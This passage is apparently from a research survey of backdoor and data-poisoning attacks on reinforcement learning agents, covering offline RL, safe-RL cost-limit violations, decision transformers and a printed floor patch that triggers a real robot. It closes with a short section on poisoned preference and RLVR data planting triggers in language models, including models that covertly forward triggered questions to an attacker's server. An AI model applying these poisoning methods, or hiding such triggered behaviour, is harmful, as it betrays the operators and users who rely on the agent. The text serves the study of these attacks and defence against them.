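Gong and colleagues conclude that no algorithm they tested was immune, which holds for averages across the four tasks but not for every task. An offline version of soft actor-critic scored 496 in Hopper without the trigger and 497 with it, because it had barely learned the task and had little performance to lose. In Carla-Lane, its score fell from −16 to −135, which counts as a 94% loss because the researchers measured returns relative to the worst policy's score. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) fell only from 420 to 379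 in that task.

For the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained the poisoned agents for another tenth of the original training time on the clean records that the attack had replaced. This hardly weakened the backdoor, perhaps because clean records don't contain the trigger and so never directly contradict what the agent has learned about it.

### Getting past conservative algorithms

An offline agent can overrate an action missing from its data because it can't try the action during training. Many offline algorithms are therefore conservative. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses among actions similar to those in the data, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unseen actions. This caution can also weaken an attack, because very bad actions are often unfamiliar.

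Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack for these algorithms that poisons 5% of the data. The attacker first trains a Q-network on the clean dataset and calculates each transition's temporal-difference error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$\left|\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right|$$

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best action in the next state is worth 10. The first two terms add up to $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. If the network values the current action at 4, the error is 6, and learning from this transition would change the estimate a lot. The attacker poisons the 5% of transitions with the largest errors. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also links large errors to strong influence on the trained model.

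The attacker then uses the Q-network to make each action worse:

$$\tilde{a} \leftarrow a - \eta\, \nabla_a Q(\delta(s), a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ points towards actions of higher value, so subtracting it lowers the value. The attacker takes only a few steps with a small step size $\eta$, which keeps the new action close to one already in the dataset. This makes a conservative algorithm less likely to reject it.

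| Trigger | CQL: BAFFLE | CQL: CS-GBA | IQL: BAFFLE | IQL: CS-GBA | BCQ: BAFFLE | BCQ: CS-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,402 | 3,430 | 1,227 | 1,429 | 2,052 | 2,035 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,336 | 452 | 511 | 141 | 1,081 | 372 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,234 | 3,166 | 896 | 877 | 1,344 | 1,078 |
| Every 50 steps | 3,345 | 3,176 | 1,064 | 1,061 | 1,969 | 1,518 |
| 20 steps in a row | 2,175 | 1,791 | 825 | 829 | 2,015 | 1,169 |

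*Average return in Walker2D. BAFFLE poisoned 10% of the data and CS-GBA 5%.*

With a trigger every ten steps, the CQL agent lost 87% of its return under CS-GBA and 61% under BAFFLE. With a trigger every 20 steps, it lost only 8% and 5%, respectively. In Half Cheetah, the two attacks did almost equal damage to CQL even when triggers were most frequent. CS-GBA's clearest advantage in Hopper was stealth, since the CQL agent's return without the trigger was 1,941 under CS-GBA and 951 under BAFFLE.

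The choice of transitions seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues picked the 5% at random and kept the rest of their method, the Walker2D agent still earned 2,972 with a trigger every ten steps, compared with 452 with the full method. But they don't report how much returns vary between training runs, and the variation may be large. For BAFFLE against CQL in this setting, Gong and colleagues reported a return of 2,297 and Zhao and colleagues measured 1,336, a bigger difference than the one between BAFFLE and CS-GBA.

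### A backdoor that waits for a deletion request

In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who contributes two batches of data to a shared dataset. Both contain the trigger and high rewards, but one shows bad actions and the other good ones. While the agent learns from both, the good examples partly cancel the effect of the bad ones. The attacker then asks the data's owner to delete the good batch, as privacy rules may allow, and the owner retrains the agent on the remaining data.

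In Hopper, an agent trained with TD3+BC lost 173 points to a ten-step trigger before the deletion and 934 after it. It lost 244 when the same amount of ordinary data was deleted instead. The loss grew in all six combinations of task and algorithm, though not always because the trigger did more harm. In Walker2D, the BCQ agent earned about 1,800 with the trigger both before and after the deletion, and its loss grew because its return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654. One Hopper agent already lost 26% of its return before the deletion, so its backdoor was never well hidden. The attack fails if the owner deletes all of a contributor's data at once.

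### Policies that copy instead of maximising reward

Behavioural cloning, the copying method that BACKDOORL used, ignores rewards. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a cloned agent without altering any actions in the dataset. They added a red patch to some of the Car Racing images in which the demonstrator accelerated. Poisoning 2.31% of the dataset raised the share of triggered images at which the agent accelerated from 31% to 96%, and the agent's normal return hardly changed. The attacker can only choose an action that the demonstrators already take, such as accelerating, but could make a car do it at a red light.

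Decision transformers also copy actions, but they predict each one from a sequence of recent states, actions and "returns-to-go" (the total reward still to come). At deployment, the user enters a high return-to-go to ask for good performance. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *TrojanTO* that changing the rewards during backdoor training made almost no difference to these models.

Their attacker alters a finished model instead of publishing data. InfrectroRL's attacker does too, but this one trains the model further on ten trajectories, about 0.3% of an average dataset in their tests. The training alternates between adjusting the trigger and the model's weights. Across six tasks and three related architectures, the model took the target action 71.9% of the time and kept 91.4% of its normal return. BAFFLE reached 36.9% and 79.2% on the same measures, but it was not designed to produce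 one exact action, and its attacker can't alter the model.

TrojanTO's success rates vary widely around their average. With the standard decision transformer, success was 100% in Half Cheetah and 29.6% in a maze task. Success also depended on the target action. In a preliminary Walker2D test, Dai and colleagues reached 99.3% when the target set every control to its maximum, but only 11.0% when it set every control to zero. Results for extreme targets, such as the one Rathbun and colleagues used to test Daze on similar robots, may therefore overstate how precisely an attacker can steer a robot.

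Fine-tuning on ten clean trajectories cut TrojanTO's success rate to nearly zero in Half Cheetah, whereas BAFFLE's backdoors had survived fine-tuning. However, the two measure success differently. TrojanTO counts an attack as successful only if every control is close to its target, so a small shift counts as failure. Dai and colleagues note that the fine-tuned model's actions stayed near the target.

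### Breaking a safety limit

In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must keep its expected total cost below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \kappa$$

$V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost under policy $\pi$. For example, a robot may earn rewards for approaching a goal and incur costs for entering hazardous areas.

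The PNAct attacker wants the triggered agent to exceed the cost limit while earning at least as much reward as before, whereas most earlier attackers tried to lower the agent's reward. A triggered robot drives through a hazard instead of around it and may reach the goal sooner, so an owner who monitors only the reward would see nothing wrong.

The attacker controls the training and starts with two policies, a safe one that respects the limit and an unsafe one that ignores costs. In every state, both policies suggest an action. When the trigger is present, the unsafe suggestion is the positive example, $a^+$, and the safe one is the negative example, $a^-$. Without the trigger, the roles are reversed. The backdoored policy learns to move towards the positive example and away from the negative one by minimising

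$$\lambda\, J(\pi(s), a^+) - (1-\lambda)\, J(\pi(s), a^-)$$

where $J$ measures the distance between two actions and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the examples. Suppose that steering at 0 takes the robot through a hazard and steering at 0.8 takes it around. If $J$ is the squared difference and $\lambda = 0.75$, the best steering value is −0.4 with the trigger and 1.2 without it. The negative example pushes the agent beyond the action it is copying, so in normal conditions it gives hazards a wider berth than the safe policy does. This may be why the backdoored agents often had lower costs without the trigger than the safe policies they learned from, which Guo and colleagues also put down to the negative examples.

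The experiments used three simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. The trigger was five vases arranged in a cross, which had little effect on the costs of safe agents without a backdoor. In one typical case, the trigger raised a backdoored robot's average cost from 22.9 to 55.2 and its reward from 21.0 to 24.3.

The attack was effective in 41 of 45 settings by the researchers' definition, which requires only that the average cost rise and end above 25. Three settings passed by less than one point. Costs varied so widely between episodes that the standard deviation was often as large as the average. All four failures came when the attacker poisoned only about one episode in 20 or 25.

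### Language models

Poisoned preference data can plant triggers in language models too. According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier studies found that poisoning 1% to 5% of the human preference data could steer a model. The trigger doesn't always work well on new prompts. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models learned to prefer the attacker's response in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, but the attack had limited success on unseen prompts. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that poisoning less than 2% of the training set can plant a trigger that weakens a model's safeguards, even when a program checks the model's answers and sets the reward. Even clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor from an earlier stage of training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026)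 taught two models to forward triggered questions to an attacker's server. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding earned rewards, and the share of triggered questions they forwarded rose from around zero to about 30% in one model and 73% in the other. In a related test without a trigger, the effect disappeared when the initial poisoning was too light.

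## Which triggers and moments do attackers choose, and do they work on real robots?

An attacker has to choose what the trigger looks like, when to insert it during training, and whether it is something that could occur in the agent's surroundings. In TrojDRL, the attacker pasted a grey patch onto the game's video frames at regular intervals. Later attackers calculate the best moments and patterns, or use ordinary events such as a nearby car changing speed. Some triggers also work outside simulation. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) laid a printed patch on the floor, and it triggered the backdoor in their robot in 83.5% of trials.

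### Choosing the most damaging moments

In BadRL, Cui et al. poison only the states where the target action would do the most harm. They measure this by the attack value:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^+)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the clean task and $Q^*$ is its Q-function. Suppose a car nears a junction where braking is worth 8 and accelerating, the target action, is worth 2. The attack value is then 6. On an empty road, where both actions are worth about the same, the attack value is close to 0. The attacker keeps a list of the attack values seen so far and poisons a state only if its attack value ranks near the top. The rest of the attack resembles TrojDRL's strong version, in that the attacker forces actions and gives fixed false rewards.

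Cui et al. call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm. But the attacker needs unlimited practice in a simulator of the clean task to estimate $Q^*$ in advance. Their example is an attacker who drives their own car around the area where the victim's car will operate. An attacker with an accurate $Q^*$ has in effect already solved the task, since the best policy is to pick the action with the highest value.

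The attacker also tunes the trigger's pixels so that triggered and clean images push the network's weights in related directions. Ordinary training should then reinforce the backdoor instead of overwriting it. Tuning the pixels requires gradients from a policy network, which is hard to reconcile with a black-box attack.

In four Atari games, Cui et al. poisoned only 0.002% to 0.003% of the training steps:

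| Game | Success: BadRL | Success: TrojDRL | Return lost: BadRL | Return lost: TrojDRL | Steps with trigger: BadRL | Steps with trigger: TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 87.8 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| Breakout | 100 | 26.8 | 84.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Q*bert | 100 | 35.3 | 75.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Space Invaders | 100 | 15.9 | 76.1 | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.6 |

*Percentages, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns give the share of steps in which the attacker showed the trigger during testing.*

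In Breakout, a trigger in one step out of 200 reduced the agent's return by 85%, so good timing at deployment can replace the long runs of triggers that TrojDRL used. The comparison of success rates is less fair to TrojDRL because it was tested at about an eighth of its usual poisoning rate. The trigger pattern also mattered. When the researchers tuned it to fool the network directly, the attack still succeeded every time in Pong and Q*bert but only 0.4% of the time in Breakout.

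The most damaging states, which BadRL poisons, are also the ones where the backdoor is hardest to teach, a drawback that Cui et al. don't discuss. The attack value largely measures the future reward that the agent loses by taking the attacker's action, and a fixed false reward has to outweigh that loss. If the gap of 6 at the junction comes from later rewards, false rewards of +1 and −1 are too small to close it. This didn't weaken BadRL in the Atari games, presumably because one wrong move there loses little reward, but it may have contributed to the poor result of BadRL's simplified version on Highway Merge.

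Kalra and colleagues suggest a way to time the trigger at deployment without a Q-function. They use the entropy of a cloned agent's action probabilities, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability across actions. Low entropy suggests that only one action is appropriate. For example, accelerating on a straight road may do no harm, but accelerating into a sharp bend can take the car off the track. Low entropy is an imperfect guide because an agent can also be confident when a mistake would do no harm.

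*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) describes an attacker who optimises the moments of attack and the backdoored behaviour together, instead of ranking states by a rule. The backdoored policy can differ from the clean one, but its return must stay within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the victim would lose at most 5% of that return.

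### Triggers that are ordinary events

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, proposed using in-distribution triggers, which are patterns that can occur in the normal task. In Breakout, such a trigger could be the ball reaching a certain place at a certain speed and angle. A grey patch in the corner of the screen is an out-of-distribution trigger, because it can't appear unless somebody edits the image.

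Researchers used such triggers before the term existed. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a self-driving car meant to prevent traffic jams. When people try to drive at a steady speed around a circular track, their speeds soon begin to differ, and their small corrections grow into stop-and-go waves. A single well-controlled car can smooth out these waves.

The car observes the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, and the trigger is a particular combination of these values. A malicious driver nearby can partly control the combination by speeding up or slowing down. In the congestion attack, the trigger makes the backdoored car brake and accelerate in a way that brings back the traffic waves. In the insurance attack, it makes the car accelerate into the vehicle in front.

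Wang and colleagues designed the trigger by taking combinations that are physically possible in traffic and keeping those that were hard to tell from genuine data. They then retrained a clean controller on a mixture of genuine and triggered examples. In simulations of one-lane and two-lane circuits, the car's reward without the trigger fell by at most 1%. BACKDOORL, by a different Wang and colleagues, objects that the method relies on well-understood traffic physics. An attacker would need comparable knowledge of any other task.

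Ashcraft and Karra used a simpler setting, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains an extra line of three lava squares. The trigger appears when that line forms a "T" or a cross with the river, and the attacker wants the agent to walk into this pattern. After 40 million frames of training, one agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger. It walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the pattern.

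They treated the normal task and the backdoor as two tasks that the agent learns in parallel, and found that putting the trigger in 10% to 20% of the training data often worked. This is hundreds of times TrojDRL's poisoning rate.

The proofs for BadRL and SleeperNets also assume that triggered states never occur in normal play. In-distribution triggers break this assumption by design, so the attacker has to rely on the trigger being rare. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes the necessary conditions as "exceedingly rare" in normal operation, and notes that researchers had hardly studied such triggers since 2021.

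### How hard are these triggers to learn?

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, trained several thousand agents in four environments, three of them with in-distribution triggers:

| Environment | Main trigger | In-distribution? | Clean agents that learned the task | Poisoned agents that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | All observed values shifted or multiplied | No | 92.2% | 53.8% |
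| Randomized LavaWorld | Lava squares in a cross or an arrow | Yes | 100% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | A sequence of wall colours | Yes | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Two moving blocks at set angles to the robot | Yes | 100% | 99.6% |

*Share of trained agents that reached a 95% success rate. The two LavaWorld rows include some further trigger patterns.*

In Randomized LavaWorld, the trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which can occur by chance because ten lava squares are placed at random. The agent has to recognize the cross among other lava squares wherever it appears, and step into one of its squares while avoiding all other lava. Of 741 poisoned agents, 622 learned the normal task, but only 99 learned to walk into the cross reliably.

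The robot in Modified Safety Gymnasium had a much easier pattern to learn. It should drive to a green circle, but two blocks in fixed positions around the robot make it head for a red one instead. Because the blocks move with the robot, they produce nearly constant values in the same few lidar readings, which Ashcraft and colleagues compare to setting those readings by hand. This in-distribution trigger is therefore almost as simple for the network to learn as a patch.

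Agents learned two of the three in-distribution triggers more often than they learned LavaWorld's out-of-distribution trigger, so these results don't show that in-distribution triggers are harder to learn in general. The networks and training methods also differed between environments, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

A backdoor can activate by mistake even when its exact trigger is rare. In Colorful Memory, a task where the agent has to remember an object and find a matching one, the trigger was a pattern of nine wall squares, each in one of six colours. There are $6^9$, or about 10 million, possible patterns, so the exact trigger would almost never occur by chance, but the agents often reacted to patterns that resembled it. The researchers reduced these false activations by putting near-copies of the trigger in half of the clean training environments and rewarding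 normal behaviour there.

Measuring success was also harder. In Randomized LavaWorld, clean agents passed 23% to 25% of the triggered tests, probably because an agent that reaches the goal without seeing the cross has behaved correctly. The backdoored agents scored 93%, but the researchers selected them from the minority that trained well.

### Calculating the trigger

Ma and colleagues preset the triggers for UNIDOOR by fixing one or more observed values, often at an extreme. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, one trigger sets the cart's position to −4.8. *TooBadRL* uses three calculations instead of preset choices like these.

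The attacker first lets the victim's agent train without interference, regularly recording its score. The attacker compares the latest group of scores with the previous group using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which considers the size and direction of the paired differences without assuming that they follow a bell curve. The attack begins when the test finds no significant change at a threshold of 0.05.

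In Hopper, the agent's normal return stayed near zero when poisoning began at the start of training, so waiting clearly helped. But a test that finds no change is weak evidence that learning has levelled off, especially with few scores. With five scores per group, for example, a two-sided test can never give a p-value below 0.0625, so the attack would begin at the first check even if the agent was still improving quickly.

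To choose which value to alter, the attacker scores each part of the observation with a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among team members. Suppose the network gives "turn right" a probability of 0.2 when given neither the car's speed nor its angle, 0.3 with speed alone, 0.7 with angle alone, and 0.9 with both. Speed adds 0.1 if it is supplied first and 0.2 if it is supplied second, for an average of 0.15. Angle adds 0.5 or 0.6, for an average of 0.55. The attacker averages the size of these scores over many states and puts the trigger in the part with the highest average, here the angle.

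The attacker chooses the trigger value with a gradient search, adjusting it within its valid range until the network favours the target action as strongly as possible. The search starts from a typical state and uses the partly trained network, so the attacker must be able to compute gradients through that network.

The main comparison covered nine control tasks:

| Task | Success: TooBadRL | Success: UNIDOOR | Success: in-distribution trigger | Benign return: TooBadRL |
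|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 | 99.1 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Acrobot | 94.8 | 71.8 | 49.9 | 94.4 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 79.5 | 55.4 | 79.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 94.8 | 88.2 | 0.0 | 89.4 |
| LunarLander | 86.6 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 94.5 |
| Pendulum | 89.9 | 87.6 | 70.4 | 93.7 |
| Hopper | 98.3 | 61.3 | 1.8 | 94.1 |
| Reacher | 91.8 | 92.8 | 19.4 | 86.4 |
| Half Cheetah | 89.4 | 90.2 | 1.3 | 82.4 |

*Percentages for PPO agents, averaged over ten training runs. The in-distribution attack is Ashcraft and Karra's.*

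TooBadRL did well on every task, though UNIDOOR slightly beat it on two. TooBadRL's success rate dropped to between 54% and 74% with A2C, an algorithm related to A3C. Ashcraft and Karra's in-distribution attack almost failed on several robot tasks, but the form of its trigger may not be the reason. Those tasks have continuous actions, and the attack doesn't force the target action as TooBadRL does.

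The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 99.94% on Acrobot, but that number is a combined score for success and normal return from a separate set of runs. It also reports an average success rate of 82.9% on Half Cheetah across three algorithms, but the three figures behind it average 73.2%, which is below TrojDRL's 75.2%.

Searching for the trigger value made the largest difference in the paper's tests. In Hopper, the combined score was 0.98 with the calculated value, 0.73 with the midpoint of the range and 0.16 with a random value. Part of this gain may come from a weakness the agent already had, because the attacker picks a value that pushes even the unpoisoned network towards the target action. Showing the same trigger to a clean agent, as Kiourti and colleagues did with theirs, would separate this effect from the backdoor's.

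### Triggers in directions the network ignores

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes SpecDRL, an attack presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. SpecDRL takes nearly the opposite approach to placement, hiding the trigger in the subspaces of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive. A subspace here is a set of directions in which the observed values can change together.

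Suppose a network's preference for braking is $3x - y$, where $x$ and $y$ are two observed values. Raising $x$ by 1 and $y$ by 3 leaves the preference unchanged, since $3 - 3 = 0$. A trigger in that direction alters the observation but not the clean network's choice. Poisoned training then has to make the network respond to a change that previously had no effect.

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack In Decentralized Reinforcement Learning With Theoretical Guarantee* had also confined triggers to a subspace, but one that normal states don't use. A defender who knows what normal states look like could spot such a trigger, whereas normal states may vary along SpecDRL's directions.

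SpecDRL also selects influential time steps, using the reward still to come and the temporal-difference error. It then adjusts the false rewards to keep the agent's value estimates consistent. It achieved close to 100% success in 12 Atari games while preserving normal play. TooBadRL also had high success rates with triggers in the most influential part of the observation. The two attacks were tested on different tasks, so their results don't show which placement is better, but both can evidently work.

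### A printed patch on a real robot

A physical trigger has to work through a camera as distance and lighting change. The attacker may also control only part of what the robot senses. Huang and colleagues studied a TurtleBot3 robot that combines a camera image with 36 lidar distances. A patch on the floor changes the image but not the lidar readings, which depend on where the robot is.

The DGBA attack trains the robot on many versions of the patch. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, generates versions that suit the camera's current view. The attacker also varies their size and brightness and covers parts of them. In training, the patch fills a 16-by-16-pixel square near the bottom of an 84-by-84-pixel image, or 3.6% of the image. For the real-world test, the attacker prints one of the generated patches.

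The attacker inserts patches at the 5% of training steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, since those have the most influence on the policy. The target behaviours were to turn left, turn right, drive straight towards obstacles, or stop. All training took place in simulation, and the researchers then tested the robot in a room with fixed obstacles:

| Attack | PPO: reached goal, no trigger | PPO: obeyed trigger | TRPO: reached goal, no trigger | TRPO: obeyed trigger |
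|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | – | 93.4 | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6 | 34.5 | 82.5 | 43.9 |
| BadRL | 87.3 | 57.0 | 88.2 | 46.5 |
| SleeperNets | 88.7 | 21.3 | 87.9 | 11.9 |
| DGBA | 89.1 | 83.5 | 90.7 | 76.3 |

*Percentage of trials on the physical robot. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.*

DGBA's lead is large, but the paper doesn't report how many trials the 83.5% rate is based on or how much results varied between training runs.

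The older attacks may also have scored low mainly because the robot's speed and turning rate are continuous, rather than because it operates in the real world. SleeperNets had already done badly in the three MuJoCo tasks, which also have continuous actions. Huang and colleagues report success rates only for the physical robot, so a reader can't tell how much worse each attack did there than in simulation.

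DGBA has another advantage over them. The paper describes an attacker who can add triggers to only a small share of the training data and can't touch the rewards. But its algorithm also updates the policy directly, moving the policy's output towards the target speed and turning rate whenever the patch is present. This is supervised learning, as in BACKDOORL's final step, and it requires control of the training code.

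Each part of the method seems to help. The attack's success rate fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch instead of the diffusion model, 56.7% without the variations in size and light, and 51.6% when the attacker poisoned randomly chosen training steps. Poisoning 15% of the steps raised the attack's success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the trigger.

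Huang and colleagues say the diffusion model makes the trigger reliable as the lidar readings change. They didn't test this separately, and the lidar readings vary during training even with a fixed patch. A simpler explanation is that a network trained on many patches can better recognise one that looks slightly different through a real camera. Either way, the result counts against Ashcraft and colleagues' argument that out-of-distribution triggers are difficult or even impossible for an attacker to activate in the real world. Anyone who can enter the room can put a printed patch on the floor, even though it isn't part of the robot's normal surroundings.

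DGBA appeared in January 2026 and Daze in February. Rathbun and colleagues call Daze the first reinforcement learning backdoor to transfer to robotic hardware, but the papers appeared only weeks apart, so their dates don't establish which group ran a backdoored robot first.

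## What does each attack assume about the victim's training?

The attacks differ widely in how much access to the victim's training they require. In SCAB, the attacker supplies a practice opponent that makes only legal moves, while in BACKDOORL the attacker builds the whole agent. The table lists the access each method uses, which is sometimes less than its attacker has. TrojDRL's attacker, for example, overwrites rewards without needing to know their original values.

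| Attack | Point of entry | Reads | Writes | Knowledge of the task | Controls the algorithm? | Trigger at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, strong | Hired trainer | States, actions | States, actions, rewards | None | No | Edited image |
| TrojDRL, weak | Environment | States, actions | States, rewards | None | No | Edited image |
| BadRL | Hired trainer | States, actions | States, actions, rewards | Unlimited practice in a simulator | No | Edited image |
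| BACKDOORL | Hired trainer or model supplier | Everything | The whole policy | Can train in the same game | Yes | Opponent's moves |
| SleeperNets | Training record | Finished episodes | States, rewards | Discount factor | No | Edited input |
| Q-Incept | Training record | Finished episodes | States, actions, rewards | Learns a Q-function during the attack | No | Edited input |
| UNIDOOR | Training record | Stored transitions | States, actions, rewards | Estimates of the lowest and highest scores | No | Edited input |
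| BAFFLE | Dataset | The dataset | States, actions, rewards | The dataset only | No | Edited input |
| Daze | Simulator | States, actions | States, effects of actions | None | No | Edited input or physical object |
| TrojanentRL | Software component | Stored transitions | States, rewards | None | Only the buffer | Edited image |
| InfrectroRL | Finished weights | Weights | Weights | None | Not needed | Edited image |
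| SCAB | Supplied opponent | The game screen | Nothing directly | Can train in the same game | No | Opponent's moves |

*"States" are the observations the agent learns from. The last column describes how the researchers showed the trigger in their experiments.*

These attacks require different kinds of access, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. InfrectroRL's attacker can change every weight but doesn't see any training, while Daze's attacker can't see rewards but controls what every action does. Researchers can therefore usually find some way in which their own attack requires less than others.

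### Where the published tables disagree

Both the SleeperNets paper and the paper on TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL include a table comparing attacks. They give different answers to three questions:

| Question | Rathbun and colleagues | Vyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does SleeperNets need to know the task's dynamics? | No | Yes |
| Does BACKDOORL alter states? | Yes | No |
| Does BACKDOORL alter rewards? | Yes | No |

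When Vyas and colleagues say "dynamics", they mean the transition function, which SleeperNets never uses. Its attacker only adds up the rewards in a finished episode. The confusion may arise because Rathbun and colleagues' pseudocode lists the complete task $(S, A, R, T, \gamma)$ as an input, although the attack only needs the agent to play it.

Vyas and colleagues may instead count seeing the next state as knowledge of the dynamics, but they don't list TrojDRL as needing this knowledge, even though its attacker also sees each next state. The answer from Rathbun and colleagues is better supported, though their attacker needs one item from the task's definition, the discount factor $\gamma$. It appears in the formula for the false reward, so the attacker has to find it in the victim's settings or guess it.

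Descriptions of BadRL's attacker also differ. Rathbun and colleagues say the attacker needs full access to the victim's clean task, whereas Vyas reports in a doctoral thesis that the attacker doesn't know the environment but can practise in its simulator. These descriptions are compatible if "access" means being able to practise in the environment and "knowing" it means having its equations.

In Daze, the attacker wrote the simulator and so knows the transition function perfectly, but does not know what the victim will reward. A table with a single column for knowledge of the task would therefore be misleading for Daze, whether the entry was yes or no.

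The disagreement over BACKDOORL comes from what each group counted. Wang and colleagues let the malicious developer depart from normal training in any way, so Rathbun and colleagues list every kind of access. Vyas and colleagues seem to count only what the attack tampers with. The trigger is the opponent's own movement, so nobody edits the victim's observations. The victim learns by copying recorded actions, so it receives no false reward either. The attack alters only the reward that trains the losing policy.

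Rathbun and colleagues say their table shows the access each attack needs, and by that standard their entry for states looks wrong. But the broader entry is more useful to someone choosing a contractor, who needs to know what a dishonest one could do. A narrower entry would help someone who has the training data and wants to know where to look for tampering.

Vyas and colleagues are also inconsistent about their own attacks. Their table and a figure caption list TrojanentRL as altering actions, but their main text describes it as altering rewards "rather than directly altering actions or gradients". The table lists InfrectroRL as altering states and actions, although its attacker touches no training data. This makes sense only if they are counting the trigger and the agent's response at deployment. InfrectroRL's attacker rewrites only the weights, and the table has no column for them. Vyas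 added that column in the thesis.

### Do outer-loop attacks need more access?

Rathbun and colleagues claimed in the SleeperNets paper that outer-loop attacks require no more access than inner-loop ones. This is true if the attacker has broken into the training machine or was hired to train the agent, but not if the attacker can only tamper with the environment.

Two years later, the same three researchers and Wo Wei Lin were much more critical of outer-loop attacks. In the Daze paper, they write that these attacks often require malware with direct access to the memory of the victim's machine. They describe earlier attacks, including SleeperNets, as relying on "unrealistically invasive assumptions". Vyas and colleagues make the same objection to editing memory, adding that the attacker would have to break into a secure system, reverse-engineer private code and write attack scripts that nobody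 detects.

These objections are fair when an outsider attacks a company that trains its own agents. They don't apply to a hired trainer, who already runs the code. Even an outsider may not have to edit memory directly, because a malicious buffer like TrojanentRL's could in principle carry out an attack like SleeperNets. Many buffers hold only part of an episode, though, so the attacker's estimates of future reward would be less accurate.

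Critics and defenders of outer-loop attacks are partly arguing about different things. "Outer-loop" describes which data the attacker edits and when, while the objection about memory concerns how the attacker gets access to that data. The same edit might require a serious break-in at one company but only a single corrupted download at another.

### Is UNIDOOR less demanding than earlier attacks?

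Ma and colleagues assume that UNIDOOR's attacker can change the victim's observations and can read and modify the transitions in the replay buffer. They call these assumptions "less restrictive" than those behind TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and two other attacks, because UNIDOOR doesn't require the victim to use a particular algorithm, network, settings or training schedule.

That argument concerns how many kinds of victim the attack suits. It may well be right, but it doesn't show that the attacker needs less access. TrojDRL's weak attacker never accesses the buffer and can't change actions, whereas UNIDOOR's attacker accesses the buffer and changes actions. UNIDOOR edits data at the same point in training as SleeperNets, but it also changes actions.

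Some of the restrictions that Ma and colleagues see in earlier work are also limits on the attacker rather than conditions on the victim. Kiourti and colleagues, for example, barred the attacker from changing the algorithm or the network's architecture, but didn't require the victim to use particular ones. UNIDOOR itself requires the attacker to have estimates of the lowest and highest scores on the task, to judge how well the agent is doing.

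### Are the newer entry points really easier?

At least one earlier attack did not need access to the training code. Vyas claims in the thesis that all of them needed it, but a few paragraphs later describes TrojDRL's weak attacker as able to influence training only through the environment.

Tampered downloads also appear in earlier work. In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues included pretrained models from popular websites in their account of outsourced training, and BACKDOORL's victim may also download a finished policy. InfrectroRL's attacker saves work by starting from someone else's trained agent, but Vyas's thesis still classes the attack as white-box (requiring knowledge of the system's internals), along with TrojDRL and SleeperNets.

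Of the new restrictions on the attacker, Daze's is the best justified, because the developer of a bare physics engine has no access to rewards. But many ready-made environments, including the standard MuJoCo tasks that Rathbun and colleagues used in their tests, return a reward with each new state. Someone who published an altered copy of one could falsify the rewards directly, which is all TrojDRL's weak attacker needs. Daze matters most when the victim downloads only the physics engine and designs the task, as a robotics company with an unusual product might.

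In return, Daze's attacker must be able to ignore the agent's chosen action and carry out another, which reward poisoners don't need to do. Kiourti and colleagues' weak attacker can't change the action the model selects, but a simulator can leave that selection alone and carry out a different action. A threat model that forbids changing actions may therefore still allow Daze. Here too, whether an attack "modifies actions" depends on whether the researcher means the agent's choice, the recorded action or the action that takes effect.

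### Who shows the agent the trigger?

After the backdoor is planted, someone still has to show the trigger to the deployed agent, and most of the papers discuss this in much less detail than access to training. In the Atari experiments, the researchers edited the game image. To do the same to a working robot, an attacker would have to tamper with the data from its camera.

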